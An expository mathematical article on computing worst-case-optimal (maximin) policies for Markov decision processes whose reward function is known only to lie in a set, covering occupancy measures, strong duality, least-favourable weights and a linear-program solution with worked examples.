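# Computing worst-case-optimal policies when the reward function is uncertain

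## Choosing one policy when several reward functions are possible

In worst-case planning under reward uncertainty, an agent acts over many steps and knows how the world responds to its actions, but knows only that the right reward function, the rule that scores its actions, belongs to some set. A worst-case-optimal policy is a plan whose lowest score across that set is as high as possible. The problem arises wherever the goal is harder to specify than the environment. In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) give as examples reward models that learn from limited labelled data and systems that learn from human feedback or preferences.

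### The model and its policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a start distribution. At each step the agent observes the current state, picks an action, earns a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps from now counts γ^t times its face value. The return of a policy π under a reward function r is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

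$$R(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and policies differ in how much information they use. A stationary policy looks only at the current state. A time-dependent policy may also use the number of steps elapsed, as in "wait three steps, then leave". A history-dependent policy may use every past state and action. Any of these policies can be deterministic, meaning it never chooses an action at random, or randomized, meaning it does so in at least one state. Grand-Clément (2026), in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that these differences matter in practice, since an agent with a history-dependent policy may have to store its entire history, and a hospital would have trouble justifying treatments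 chosen at random.

When the reward function is known, a single stationary deterministic policy does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state, so randomizing or using the history gains nothing. Much of the theory of uncertain rewards is about how much of this result still holds.

By convention, the "history" in a history-dependent policy contains states and actions but no rewards. Since the reward function does not affect which states occur, the agent cannot learn from its observations which reward function is correct. An agent that could observe its rewards might identify the reward function after a single step, and would face a different problem.

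### A small example: stay or go

An example with two states shows most of the difficulties. In state s, the agent can stay or go to state g, where it remains forever. The discount factor is 0.9, and there are two possible reward functions. r1 gives a reward of 1 each time the agent stays in s, and r2 gives a reward of 2 for each step the agent spends in g. Both give 0 otherwise.

Always staying earns 10 under r1 and 0 under r2. Going at once earns 0 under r1. Under r2 it earns nothing on the first step, while the agent is moving, and 2 on every later step, for a discounted return of 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18. A policy's return vector lists its return under each reward function, so the return vectors of these two policies are (10, 0) and (0, 18). They are the only stationary deterministic policies in the example, and each has a worst-case return of 0.

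### The maximin problem

Write $\mathcal{R}$ for the reward set, the set of reward functions that the agent treats as possible. The maximin problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ R(\pi, r)$$

where π ranges over all policies, history-dependent and randomized ones included. A policy that solves it is a maximin policy, and the lowest return that this policy can suffer is the maximin value. It is common to picture an adversary who sees the policy first and then picks the reward function that hurts it most. The order matters, because the adversary picks once, for the whole course of events, and the agent commits itself before the pick.

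The obvious alternative is to average. Suppose the agent attaches a probability to each reward function and maximizes its expected return. Because the return is linear in the reward function, this amounts to an ordinary MDP with one averaged reward function, and so a stationary deterministic policy is again good enough. In the stay-or-go example, equal probabilities give an average that pays 0.5 for each stay and 1 for each step in g. Staying is then worth 5 and going 9, so the agent goes, and if r1 was right after all it earns nothing, ever. Other probabilities may tip the balance towards staying, which has the same defect under r2. No choice of weights makes the average reward a cautious one, in the sense that an agent maximizing it would have a reason to protect itself against both possibilities. (Whether a policy with a worst case above 0 exists, and how high that worst case can go, is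 a matter for a linear program.)

Maximin needs no probabilities, but it therefore cannot give less weight to an implausible reward function. If the example had a third reward function that was zero everywhere, every policy would have a worst case of 0, and maximin could not distinguish between them.

The maximin policy also depends on how the reward functions compare in size. With a single reward function, adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. But adding 5 to every reward in r2 raises every policy's return under r2 by 50. The lowest return then always comes from r1, which can yield at most 10, so the maximin policy is to stay for ever, even though r2 still favours the same behaviour as before. Using the maximin criterion therefore assumes that a unit of return under one reward function is comparable with a unit under another, and that their zero points match.

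Other criteria are less pessimistic than maximin. A policy's regret under a reward function is how far it falls short of the best policy for that function, and minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) adopts this criterion for reward sets described by linear inequalities. In the example, always staying has a maximum regret of 18 and going at once has a maximum regret of 10, so minimax regret prefers going at once, while maximin ranks the two policies equally. Adding a constant to r2 also leaves regret unchanged. Delage and Mannor use a percentile criterion, which draws on prior information about how likely the different models are. Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), describe the percentile criterion as somewhat less pessimistic than maximin.

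### Rectangular and coupled sets

A set of reward functions is rectangular if an adversary can choose the worst case in each state without limiting its choices in other states. Under the stricter condition of (s,a)-rectangularity, the adversary can choose separately for every state-action pair. If the choices in different states constrain each other, the set is coupled.

The reward set {r1, r2} is coupled because one function gives a positive reward for staying in s and none in g, and the other does the reverse. Its rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it, allows every combination of the two functions' rewards in s with their rewards in g. The hull therefore contains four reward functions: r1, r2, one that gives a reward in both states, and one that gives none in either. Every policy earns 0 under the last function, which was not in the original set, so every policy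 is a maximin policy over the hull and the maximin value is 0.

A second two-state example shows a milder loss. Grand-Clément sets the discount factor to 0, so that only the first action counts, and lets one unknown number t between 0 and 1 govern the rewards in both states:

| State | Reward for action a1 | Reward for action a2 |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | 1 − t | −1 |
| s1 | 0 | 2t − 1 |

The agent starts in either state with probability 1/2. In s0 it should take a1, whose reward is never below 0 and is lowest when t = 1. In s1 the risky action is a2, whose reward is lowest when t = 0. The adversary must choose one t for both states, so it cannot minimize both rewards at once. If the agent takes a1 in s0 and chooses each action with probability 1/2 in s1, its expected return is 1/4 for every t, because any change in t that lowers the expected reward in one state raises it equally in the other.

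Under the rectangular hull, the adversary can choose t separately in each state, so it sets t to 1 in s0 and to 0 in s1. The agent's best policy is then to take a1 in both states, which has value 0. The worst case of that policy on the original coupled set is also 0 (at t = 1), so an agent that plans against the hull loses the 1/4 it could have guaranteed on that set.

The gap can grow with the number of states. Gadot and colleagues study sets of all reward functions within a distance α of a nominal one, measured over the whole table of states and actions. Such a set is coupled, because a large deviation in one state leaves less room for deviation in the others. Its hull allows a deviation of up to α in every state at once. With Euclidean distance and 100 states, the hull therefore contains reward functions at a distance of 10α from the nominal one.

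Rectangular sets are used because they suit the Bellman recursion, the standard method for solving MDPs, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it. The robust version takes a minimum over the uncertainty set separately at each state, which is correct when the set is rectangular. Gadot and colleagues prove that on a coupled reward set the recursion still converges, but to the answer for the hull. Someone who runs it on a coupled set therefore gets an overcautious policy without any error message.

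This difficulty can be avoided when the rewards are uncertain, but generally not when the transition probabilities are. For a fixed policy, the reward function affects what the agent receives in each state but not which states it visits. The return is therefore a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights (the policy's occupancy measure) are the same whichever reward function is right. Changing a transition probability changes the weights for that state and every state downstream of it. Grand-Clément attributes the difference in difficulty to the return being linear in the rewards, and derives the main results for uncertain rewards without assuming a rectangular set.

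### Where the problem comes from

Most of the early work dealt with uncertain transition probabilities, a harder problem than uncertain rewards. Silver's 1963 MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, included both problems in its title. But Grand-Clément identifies Satia and Lave's *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973) as the first paper on robust MDPs, the name now given to worst-case planning in this model. Satia and Lave assumed that the rewards were known and the transition probabilities were not, and offered a Bayesian treatment and a game-theoretic one. The game-theoretic treatment used variants of policy iteration (a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it) for a max-min agent and for an optimistic max-max agent. Two decades later, White and Eldeib's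 *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* gave new algorithms for max-min policies when a few linear inequalities describe each unknown set of probabilities.

The field as it now exists dates from 2005, when two papers appeared within months of each other. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, were motivated by the fact that optimal policies can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which people often estimate badly. Iyengar (2005) addressed the same problem and built the theory around rectangularity, a kind of independence in which an adversary's choice today does not limit its choices tomorrow. In *Robust dynamic programming*, the technical report behind that paper, Iyengar (2002) criticized earlier work, including an early version of Nilim and El Ghaoui's paper, for using robust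 Bellman equations without the rectangularity assumption that justifies them. Iyengar also credited Nilim and El Ghaoui with finding the efficient algorithms first, and acknowledged that such an adversary "is not always appropriate".

Later work tried to relax the rectangularity assumption. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) studied sets that are rectangular by state only, and showed that the problem is computationally hard for general sets of transition probabilities. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, found coupled sets that remain manageable in models where a few shared factors drive all the transitions. In their simplest example, two states share an unknown next-state distribution w. The coupled set contains only pairs (w, w), while its rectangular hull contains every pair (w₁, w₂).

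Researchers were slower to study uncertain rewards than uncertain transitions. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) mainly studied coupled uncertainty in general, but they also showed that their problem becomes tractable when only the rewards are uncertain. Regan and Boutilier remarked that most models allowed for uncertainty in any parameter of the MDP, while the algorithms concentrated on transitions. More than ten years later, Gadot and colleagues still wrote that coupled rewards with known transitions had received little attention. They suspect that researchers preferred more challenging problems.

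Different kinds of evidence about maximin policies support different conclusions. A proof covers every MDP that meets its assumptions, which usually include finitely many states and exactly known transition probabilities. A counterexample, often with only two or three states, can refute a general claim but doesn't show how often the claim fails in practice. Similarly, a problem proved intractable in general can still be easy on the instances that people care about. Convergence analyses show how fast an algorithm approaches the maximin value, typically for policies stored as a table or for gradients computed without error. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, so the evidence for them is mostly experimental. An experiment can show that one method beat another on the tasks and reward functions tried, and can measure a trained policy's lowest return over those functions. Without the true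 maximin value for comparison, it cannot show how much better another policy would have done.

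## Proofs that a randomized stationary policy is enough

An agent that knows its reward function can act optimally without memory or randomization. If the reward function is uncertain, the agent may have to randomize, but it still needs no memory. The proof represents each policy by a table of numbers, called its occupancy measure, and shows that policies with memory produce no occupancy measures that memoryless policies can't also produce.

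### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy π is the expected discounted number of times that π takes each action in each state:

$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

Step t contributes γ^t in total, so the entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. In the stay-or-go example, the policy of going at once has an entry of 0 for staying, 1 for going, and 9 for the time spent in g. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, multiply every entry by 1 − γ, which makes the table a probability distribution. Each entry is then the probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action at a random step, where step t is chosen with probability (1 − γ)γ^t.

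Grouping the terms of the return by state and action gives

$$R(\pi,r)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same return under every reward function. The formula is also linear in the table and linear in the reward function, and nearly everything below follows from that. (If the reward also depends on the next state, r(s,a) stands for its average over next states, which the agent can compute because it knows the transition probabilities.)

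Only some tables are occupancy measures. The discounted number of visits to a state s′ has to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted number of arrivals from elsewhere:

$$\sum_{a}\mu(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\qquad\text{for every state } s'$$

Here p₀ is the start distribution and P(s′ | s,a) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s. The flow constraints come from adding up the discounted probabilities of being in s′ at each step. Step 0 contributes p₀(s′). Each later visit to s′ comes from some state s and action a one step earlier, which lead to s′ with probability P(s′ | s,a), and it is discounted by one more factor of γ than that earlier step. The derivation doesn't depend on how the policy picks its actions, so the constraints also hold for history-dependent policies.

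Let Q be the set of all tables with no negative entries that satisfy the flow constraints. Q is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides and finitely many corners. In the stay-or-go example, the constraints are μ(s,stay) + μ(s,go) = 1 + 0.9 μ(s,stay) and μ(g) = 0.9 μ(s,go) + 0.9 μ(g). Their non-negative solutions form a line segment from (10, 0, 0), the table for always staying, to (0, 1, 9), the table for going at once. In general, as Grand-Clément notes, the corners of Q are the occupancy measures of stationary deterministic policies. Such a policy therefore suffices for a known reward function, because a linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner.

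### Recovering a stationary policy from a table

Given any table μ in Q, define a stationary policy by

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_b \mu(s,b)}$$

with arbitrary actions in states where the denominator is 0, since the agent never gets there. The claim is that this policy has μ as its occupancy measure.

To prove it, write x(s) for the sum of μ(s,a) over the actions, so that μ(s,a) = x(s)π(a | s). The flow constraints become

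$$x(s')=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_s x(s)\,L(s,s'),\qquad L(s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

The discounted visits of the policy π satisfy the same equations, so π reproduces μ if the equations have only one solution. The difference d between any two solutions satisfies d(s′) = γ Σ d(s)L(s,s′). Each row of L sums to 1, so the sum of |d(s)| over all states is at most γ times itself. Since γ < 1, that sum must be 0, and the two solutions are equal.

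Every history-dependent policy has an occupancy measure in Q, so some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure and the same return under every reward function. In the stay-or-go example, a policy that stays three times and then goes has a discounted count of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 for staying and 0.729 for going. The matching stationary policy stays with probability 2.71/(2.71 + 0.729), or about 0.79, whenever it is in s. Both policies have the return vector (2.71, 13.12), so their worst case is 2.71, already better than the worst case of 0 for either deterministic stationary policy.

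The two policies have the same discounted totals but behave differently. The first always leaves after three stays, while the stationary one leaves on the first step about 21% of the time and stays 3.72 times on average. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) make this point in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* with a similar one-state example, and add that the matching stationary policy depends on the discount factor.

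Lemma 2 of Gadot and colleagues concerns whether stationary policies suffice under uncertain rewards. Its proof relies on a stationary policy that reproduces the probability of every state and action at every step, but in general no such policy exists. To match "stay three times, then go" at the first step, a stationary policy would have to stay with certainty, and then it would never leave. A time-dependent policy can match the probabilities by choosing each action with the probability it has under the original policy at that step in that state. The lemma is still correct, because the return depends only on the discounted totals of these probabilities, which a stationary policy can match.

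*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits the proof of this equivalence to Borkar (1988), who worked with countably many states, and points out that the same proof covers much more general state spaces. Laroche and colleagues wrote that they knew of no formal proof, even for finite discounted MDPs. Their own proof also covers undiscounted problems, provided the occupancy measure is σ-finite, which is always true when γ is below 1.

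### Existence of a stationary maximin policy

The main theorem now takes only a few lines. Let the reward set $\mathcal{R}$ be compact, which for tables of finitely many numbers means closed and bounded. Maximizing the worst case over all policies is the same as maximizing it over Q:

$$\sup_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} R(\pi,r)=\max_{\mu\in Q}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

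For each μ, the inner minimum exists because $\mathcal{R}$ is compact, and it varies continuously with μ because the rewards are bounded. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum, so some table μ* maximizes this minimum. The stationary policy recovered from μ* is a maximin policy. This is Proposition 4.1 in Grand-Clément's notes.

The argument does not require a rectangular reward set. The minimum is over whole reward functions, so the set may be coupled. The set need not be convex either, although Gadot and colleagues assume convexity in their version. Boundedness does matter. When Gadot and colleagues extend their method to weighted distances from a nominal reward function, they require every weight to be positive. If a reward had weight 0, the adversary could lower it without limit, and any policy that ever collected it would have a worst case of minus infinity.

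The same formula gives the worst case of a given stationary policy. One solves a system of linear equations for the policy's occupancy measure, then minimizes a linear function over $\mathcal{R}$. The minimization is easy for many coupled sets, including finite sets and polytopes. Finding the best policy takes more work and usually requires solving a linear program.

### A coin can be necessary

The theorem guarantees a stationary policy, but that policy may have to be randomized, as an example from Grand-Clément shows. There is one state with two actions, a1 and a2. The reward function r1 gives 1 for a1 and 0 for a2, and r2 does the opposite. A stationary policy that takes a1 with probability x returns x/(1 − γ) under r1 and (1 − x)/(1 − γ) under r2. Both deterministic stationary policies therefore have a worst case of 0. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 returns 1/(2(1 − γ)) under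 both reward functions, which is 5 at γ = 0.9. No policy has a better worst case, because any policy's two returns add up to 1/(1 − γ).

A deterministic policy can come close if its actions can depend on the time step. An agent that alternates actions, starting with a1, earns 5.26 under r1 and 4.74 under r2. Randomization is therefore necessary here only if the agent cannot keep track of time.

The agent could toss a coin once at the start and then repeat the chosen action forever. This policy uses memory, and it has the same occupancy measure, 5 for each action, as tossing a coin at every step. The maximin criterion therefore ranks the two policies equally. But under r1, tossing once earns either 10 or 0, while tossing at every step earns 5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.15. Anyone who cares about that difference needs a criterion other than expected return.

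The need for randomization also depends on the number of states. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) shows that deterministic policies are enough for problems with several criteria in which no single state has positive probability. Intuitively, the state itself can supply the randomness. If the state in the example also included a fresh random number between 0 and 1 at each step, the agent could take a1 whenever that number was below 1/2 and earn 5 under both reward functions without randomizing.

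### Strong duality

If the adversary had to choose first, the agent could tailor its policy to the reward function, so it would do at least as well as in the maximin problem. Strong duality is the statement that, for a convex compact reward set, it would do no better:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} R(\pi,r)=\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \max_{\pi} R(\pi,r)$$

A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Grand-Clément proves the result by writing the return in terms of μ and r and applying a minimax theorem, as do Gadot and colleagues. The theorem allows the order of the two optimizations to be swapped when the function is linear in each argument and both sets are convex and compact. Gadot and colleagues state their lemma for all convex sets, but their proof also relies on compactness.

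The change from policies to occupancy measures is necessary because the return is not linear in a policy's action probabilities. In the stay-or-go example, averaging the probabilities of "always stay" and "go at once" gives a policy that stays with probability 1/2 at each step. Its return vector is (0.91, 16.36), while the average of the two original return vectors, (10, 0) and (0, 18), is (5, 9). Averaging the two occupancy measures gives (5, 9), and the stationary policy recovered from that average stays with probability 10/11.

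When the agent considers finitely many reward functions r₁, …, r_K, there is a more direct proof, and it also shows where the least-favourable weights come from. Let v* be the maximin value and let V be the set of return vectors of all policies. Since V is the image of Q under a linear map, it is convex. Let U be the set of vectors whose every coordinate exceeds v*. No return vector lies in U, because its policy would then have a worst case above v*. Two convex sets with no point in common can be separated by a hyperplane, so there are numbers w₁, …, w_K, not all 0, such that

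$$\sum_i w_i v_i\ \le\ \sum_i w_i u_i\qquad\text{for all } v\in V \text{ and } u\in U$$

None of the w's can be negative, because the coordinates of u can grow without limit and a negative w would then push the right side below any bound. We can divide the w's by their sum so that they add up to 1. As u approaches the vector whose coordinates all equal v*, the right side approaches v*, so Σ wᵢR(π, rᵢ) ≤ v* for every policy π.

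The left side of the last inequality is the return of π under the averaged reward function Σ wᵢrᵢ, so the best achievable return under that average is at most v*. It is also at least v*, because a maximin policy has return at least v* under each rᵢ and therefore under any average of them. The two sides of the duality equation are therefore equal if the adversary may choose averages.

### Convex hulls and least-favourable weights

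The equation can fail for a finite set of two or more reward functions because such a set is not convex. In the coin example, an agent that knows whether r1 or r2 applies earns 10, while the maximin value is 5. The convex hull of the set also contains every weighted average of the reward functions. The adversary can then choose the average that pays 1/2 for either action, and every policy earns 5.

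Replacing the reward set with its convex hull changes neither the maximin policies nor the maximin value. A policy's return under an average of reward functions is the same average of its returns under those functions, so it can't fall below the lowest of them. Each policy therefore has the same worst case over the hull as over the original set. The rectangular hull, by contrast, can lower the maximin value, as it does in the stay-or-go example.

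The replacement depends on the agent not observing its rewards. An agent that observed them could tell r1 from r2 in the coin example, but it would learn nothing useful from a reward of 1/2 for everything. Grand-Clément shows that observing rewards does not raise the maximin value if the set is convex from the start. By strong duality, even an agent that knows which member of the set it faces can get no more than the maximin value against the least favourable one.

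The weights wᵢ from the proof are the least-favourable weights. They minimise the optimal return under the weighted average of the reward functions, and that minimum is the maximin value. In the coin example, both weights are 1/2.

The weights are useful mainly for certifying that a policy is optimal. For any weights, least favourable or not, the best return under the averaged reward function is an upper bound on the maximin value, and solving an ordinary MDP gives it. The worst-case return of any policy is a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, the policy is optimal. In the stay-or-go example, equal weights give an upper bound of 9, and the policy that stays with probability 10/11 gives a lower bound of 5, so the maximin value is between 5 and 9.

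A maximin policy earns a return of exactly v* under every reward function with a positive least-favourable weight. It earns at least v* under all the reward functions, so if it earned more under one with a positive weight, the weighted average would exceed v*, which the proof rules out.

Computing the least-favourable weights and then running a standard MDP solver on the averaged reward function may not give a maximin policy. Every maximin policy is optimal for that average, but other policies can be too. In the coin example, all policies earn 5 under the average, including "always a1", whose worst case is 0.

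### What the proofs assume

Without some of these assumptions, memory or a clock can become valuable.

| Assumption | Role in the proofs |
|---|---|
| There are finitely many states and actions | Q has finitely many dimensions and corners |
| The discount factor is below 1 and is the same for every reward function | All entries of μ are finite, and one table gives the returns under every reward function |
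| The agent knows the transition probabilities, which do not depend on the reward function | Q is the same whichever reward function is right |
| Rewards depend only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state | The return is a weighted sum of the entries of μ |
| The start distribution is known, and the agent commits itself once, at the start | p₀ is part of the flow constraints |
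| The agent judges a policy by its expected return | The return is linear in μ |
| The agent does not observe its rewards | A policy has the same μ under every reward function |
| The agent may randomize, and the adversary picks one reward function before any random draw | The agent can reach every point of Q, not only the corners |
| The reward set is closed and bounded | A worst reward function and a best policy exist |
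| The reward set is convex, or the adversary may use its hull (duality only) | The minimax theorem applies |

### Why the argument fails for uncertain transitions

For each fixed set of transition probabilities, a history-dependent policy has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancy measure, but that counterpart can differ from one set of probabilities to the next. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the agent alternates between a state s₀ and one of two others, G, with reward 1, and B, with reward 0. The agent does not know whether a1 leads from s₀ to G and a2 to B, or the reverse. The best stationary policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 at every visit to s₀, for a return of 2.37 at γ = 0.9. An agent with memory can choose at random on the first visit, observe the next state, and then always choose the action that leads to G. Its expected return is 4.29 in either case.

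The stationary counterpart of this policy takes a1 with probability 0.905 if a1 is the good action and 0.095 if a2 is. Each version matches the agent with memory in one case and does badly in the other, and no single stationary policy matches it in both. With uncertain rewards, one stationary policy can match the agent with memory under every possible reward function, because the agent learns nothing about the reward function from the states it visits.

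Strong duality and the convex hull cause problems for a related reason. The return involves products of transition probabilities from successive steps. Suppose that an unknown probability q governs two moves in a row, and that the agent receives a reward of 1 if both moves succeed or both fail. Before discounting, the expected reward is q² + (1 − q)², which is 1 at q = 0 and q = 1 but only 1/2 at their average, q = 1/2. An adversary that can choose only the two extremes cannot lower this reward, but one that can also choose averages of them can halve it.

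## Solving the problem exactly with a linear program

If the transition probabilities are known, solving a single linear program gives a maximin policy, the maximin value and the least-favourable weights. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard software can solve it in time polynomial in its size. The unknowns in this program are the entries of the occupancy measure. Grand-Clément knows of no linear program whose unknowns are the action probabilities, even for an ordinary MDP.

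### The program and its dual

For a reward set {r₁, …, r_K}, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\mu,\,t}\quad & t\\ \text{subject to}\quad & t\le \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a), && i=1,\dots,K\\ & \sum_a \mu(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a), && \text{for every state } s'\\ & \mu\ge 0\end{aligned}$$

The first K constraints keep t at or below the return under each reward function. Maximizing t raises it to the lowest of those returns, so the optimal t is the maximin value. Dividing each entry of the optimal μ by the total for its state then gives a stationary maximin policy. With K = 1, this linear program is the standard one for an ordinary MDP.

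Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose solutions bound the first. To derive it, attach a multiplier wᵢ ≥ 0 to each reward constraint and a multiplier v(s′) of either sign to each flow constraint, and add the weighted constraints to the objective:

$$t\Big(1-\sum_i w_i\Big)+\sum_s p_0(s)\,v(s)+\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\Big[\sum_i w_i r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')-v(s)\Big]$$

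For any μ and t that satisfy the constraints, this sum is at least t, since the flow constraints contribute nothing and each reward constraint contributes something non-negative. If the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the first term vanishes. If every square bracket is zero or less, so is the last term. What remains, Σ p₀(s)v(s), is then an upper bound on t, and the dual looks for the lowest such bound:

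$$\begin{aligned}\min_{w,\,v}\quad & \sum_s p_0(s)\,v(s)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & v(s)\ge \sum_i w_i r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') && \text{for every } s,a\\ & \sum_i w_i=1,\quad w\ge 0\end{aligned}$$

For fixed w, this is the usual program for the best return in an MDP with the averaged reward function Σ wᵢrᵢ. Minimizing over w too gives the averaged reward function whose best return is lowest, so the optimal w are the least-favourable weights. The two programs have the same optimal value, which is strong duality again, here for a finite set of reward functions. Solvers normally report the multipliers along with the solution, so no extra computation is needed to find the weights.

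Both programs appeared, with costs in place of rewards, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003), where the task was to plan paths for a robot that had to avoid hidden sensors. The paper interprets the weights as the probabilities the adversary should use to choose among the cost functions at random, and notes that drawing one at the start has the same expected effect as drawing a new one at every step. For example, a guard with several cameras but only one monitor should pick a camera at random at each step, using the least-favourable weights as probabilities.

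The policy should come from μ, not v. Choosing actions according to v gives only a best response to the weights, as McMahan and colleagues note. An optimal solution may also overstate the value of states the agent does not start in, because the objective ignores v there. Grand-Clément gives an example with one known reward function in which the policy read from such a solution earns 1/4, although 1/2 is possible.

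### Stay or go, solved by hand

In the stay-or-go example, let x be the discounted number of stays. The flow constraint for s gives μ(s,go) = 1 − 0.1x, and the constraint for g gives μ(g) = 9 − 0.9x. The return is x under r1 and 2(9 − 0.9x) = 18 − 1.8x under r2. The first rises with x and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at x = 18/2.8 = 45/7. The maximin value is therefore 45/7, or about 6.43.

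The stationary maximin policy stays with probability

$$\frac{45/7}{45/7+5/14}=\frac{18}{19}$$

each time the agent is in s. A single coin toss at the start can do the same job. If the agent stays for ever with probability 9/14 and goes at once with probability 5/14, its discounted number of stays is 10 × 9/14 = 45/7, so the occupancy measure is the same.

For the dual, put weight w on r1 and 1 − w on r2. Staying for ever is then worth 10w and going at once is worth 18(1 − w). The larger of these is lowest when they are equal, at w = 9/14, where both are worth 45/7. So the least-favourable weights are 9/14 on r1 and 5/14 on r2. The primal and dual values agree, which proves that no policy can guarantee more than 45/7. (The number 9/14 turns up both as a weight and as the probability of staying for ever only because each deterministic policy earns nothing under one of the two reward functions.)

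The weights also measure how sensitive the maximin value is to each reward function. Adding a bonus c to every policy's return under r2 gives the equation x = 18 − 1.8x + c, so the value rises by 5/14 per unit of bonus until c = 10, when the agent stays forever and the value is 10. Beyond that, r2 has weight 0 and increasing the bonus doesn't change the value.

### How much randomization the agent needs

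If this linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible region. At a corner, the number of non-zero unknowns is at most the number of constraints, not counting μ ≥ 0. With |S| states, there are |S| + K constraints. The unknown t takes up one place, which leaves at most |S| + K − 1 positive entries in μ. Each state the agent visits needs at least one of them. An unvisited state has no positive entries and its flow constraint becomes 0 = 0, so both the state and its constraint can be left out of the count. The policy at this corner therefore uses at most K − 1 more actions than a deterministic policy would.

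With two reward functions, this means that some maximin policy randomizes in at most one state, between two actions, however many states there are. The bound drops by one for each reward function under which the policy earns more than t, because that constraint's slack variable is then nonzero and counts toward the limit on nonzero variables. But a solver that stops in the interior of the set of optimal solutions, as interior-point methods can, may return a policy that randomizes more than necessary.

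A similar count shows that some maximin policy is a mixture of at most K deterministic policies, with one drawn at random at the start. The unknowns are now t and the probabilities of the deterministic stationary policies. There are K reward constraints, plus one requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. A corner has at most K + 1 non-zero unknowns, one of which is t, so at most K policies have positive probability.

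These bounds are better known from constrained MDPs, where the agent maximizes one return while keeping several others at or above fixed minimums. The maximin problem takes this form if the agent maximizes the return under r_K subject to a return of at least the maximin value under each of the other K − 1 reward functions. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) reviews earlier results by Feinberg and Shwartz that give the same two bounds even for countably many states. Those results also show that the agent can randomize only in a finite number of early steps and then follow a deterministic stationary policy. In the stay-or-go example, the agent needs to randomize only at step 0, where it stays with probability 9/14. If it is still in s after that, it always stays.

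Denardo and colleagues add that the deterministic policies in the mixture can form a chain in which neighbours differ in only one state. They also give an algorithm that finds the mixture:

1. Choose a deterministic policy that uses only actions with positive entries in μ.
2. Subtract as large a multiple of its occupancy measure as possible, until some entry reaches 0. The multiple is that policy's probability.
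3. In the state where this happened, switch to another action that still has a positive entry, and repeat.

In the stay-or-go example, the algorithm starts with "always stay" and subtracts 9/14 of its table, (10, 0, 0), which uses up all the stays. The remainder is 5/14 of the table for going at once. *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (2012) develops this into an efficient method for constrained problems that first computes an optimal stationary policy and then splits it.

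The bound is tighter when the constraints overlap. For constrained problems with long-run average costs, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that r + 1 deterministic policies are enough if the binding constraints span only r dimensions. A similar bound holds for the discounted maximin problem. If a thousand reward functions are all weighted sums of the same five features, a policy's return under each of them depends only on its five discounted feature totals, and a mixture of at most six deterministic policies can reproduce any policy's totals.

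### The size of the program

With |A| actions in each state, the program has |S||A| + 1 unknowns and |S| + K constraints, besides the requirement that μ be non-negative. Each extra reward function adds only one constraint, though that constraint can contain |S||A| reward values. By comparison, there are |A|^|S| deterministic stationary policies, or about 10³⁰ for 100 states and two actions.

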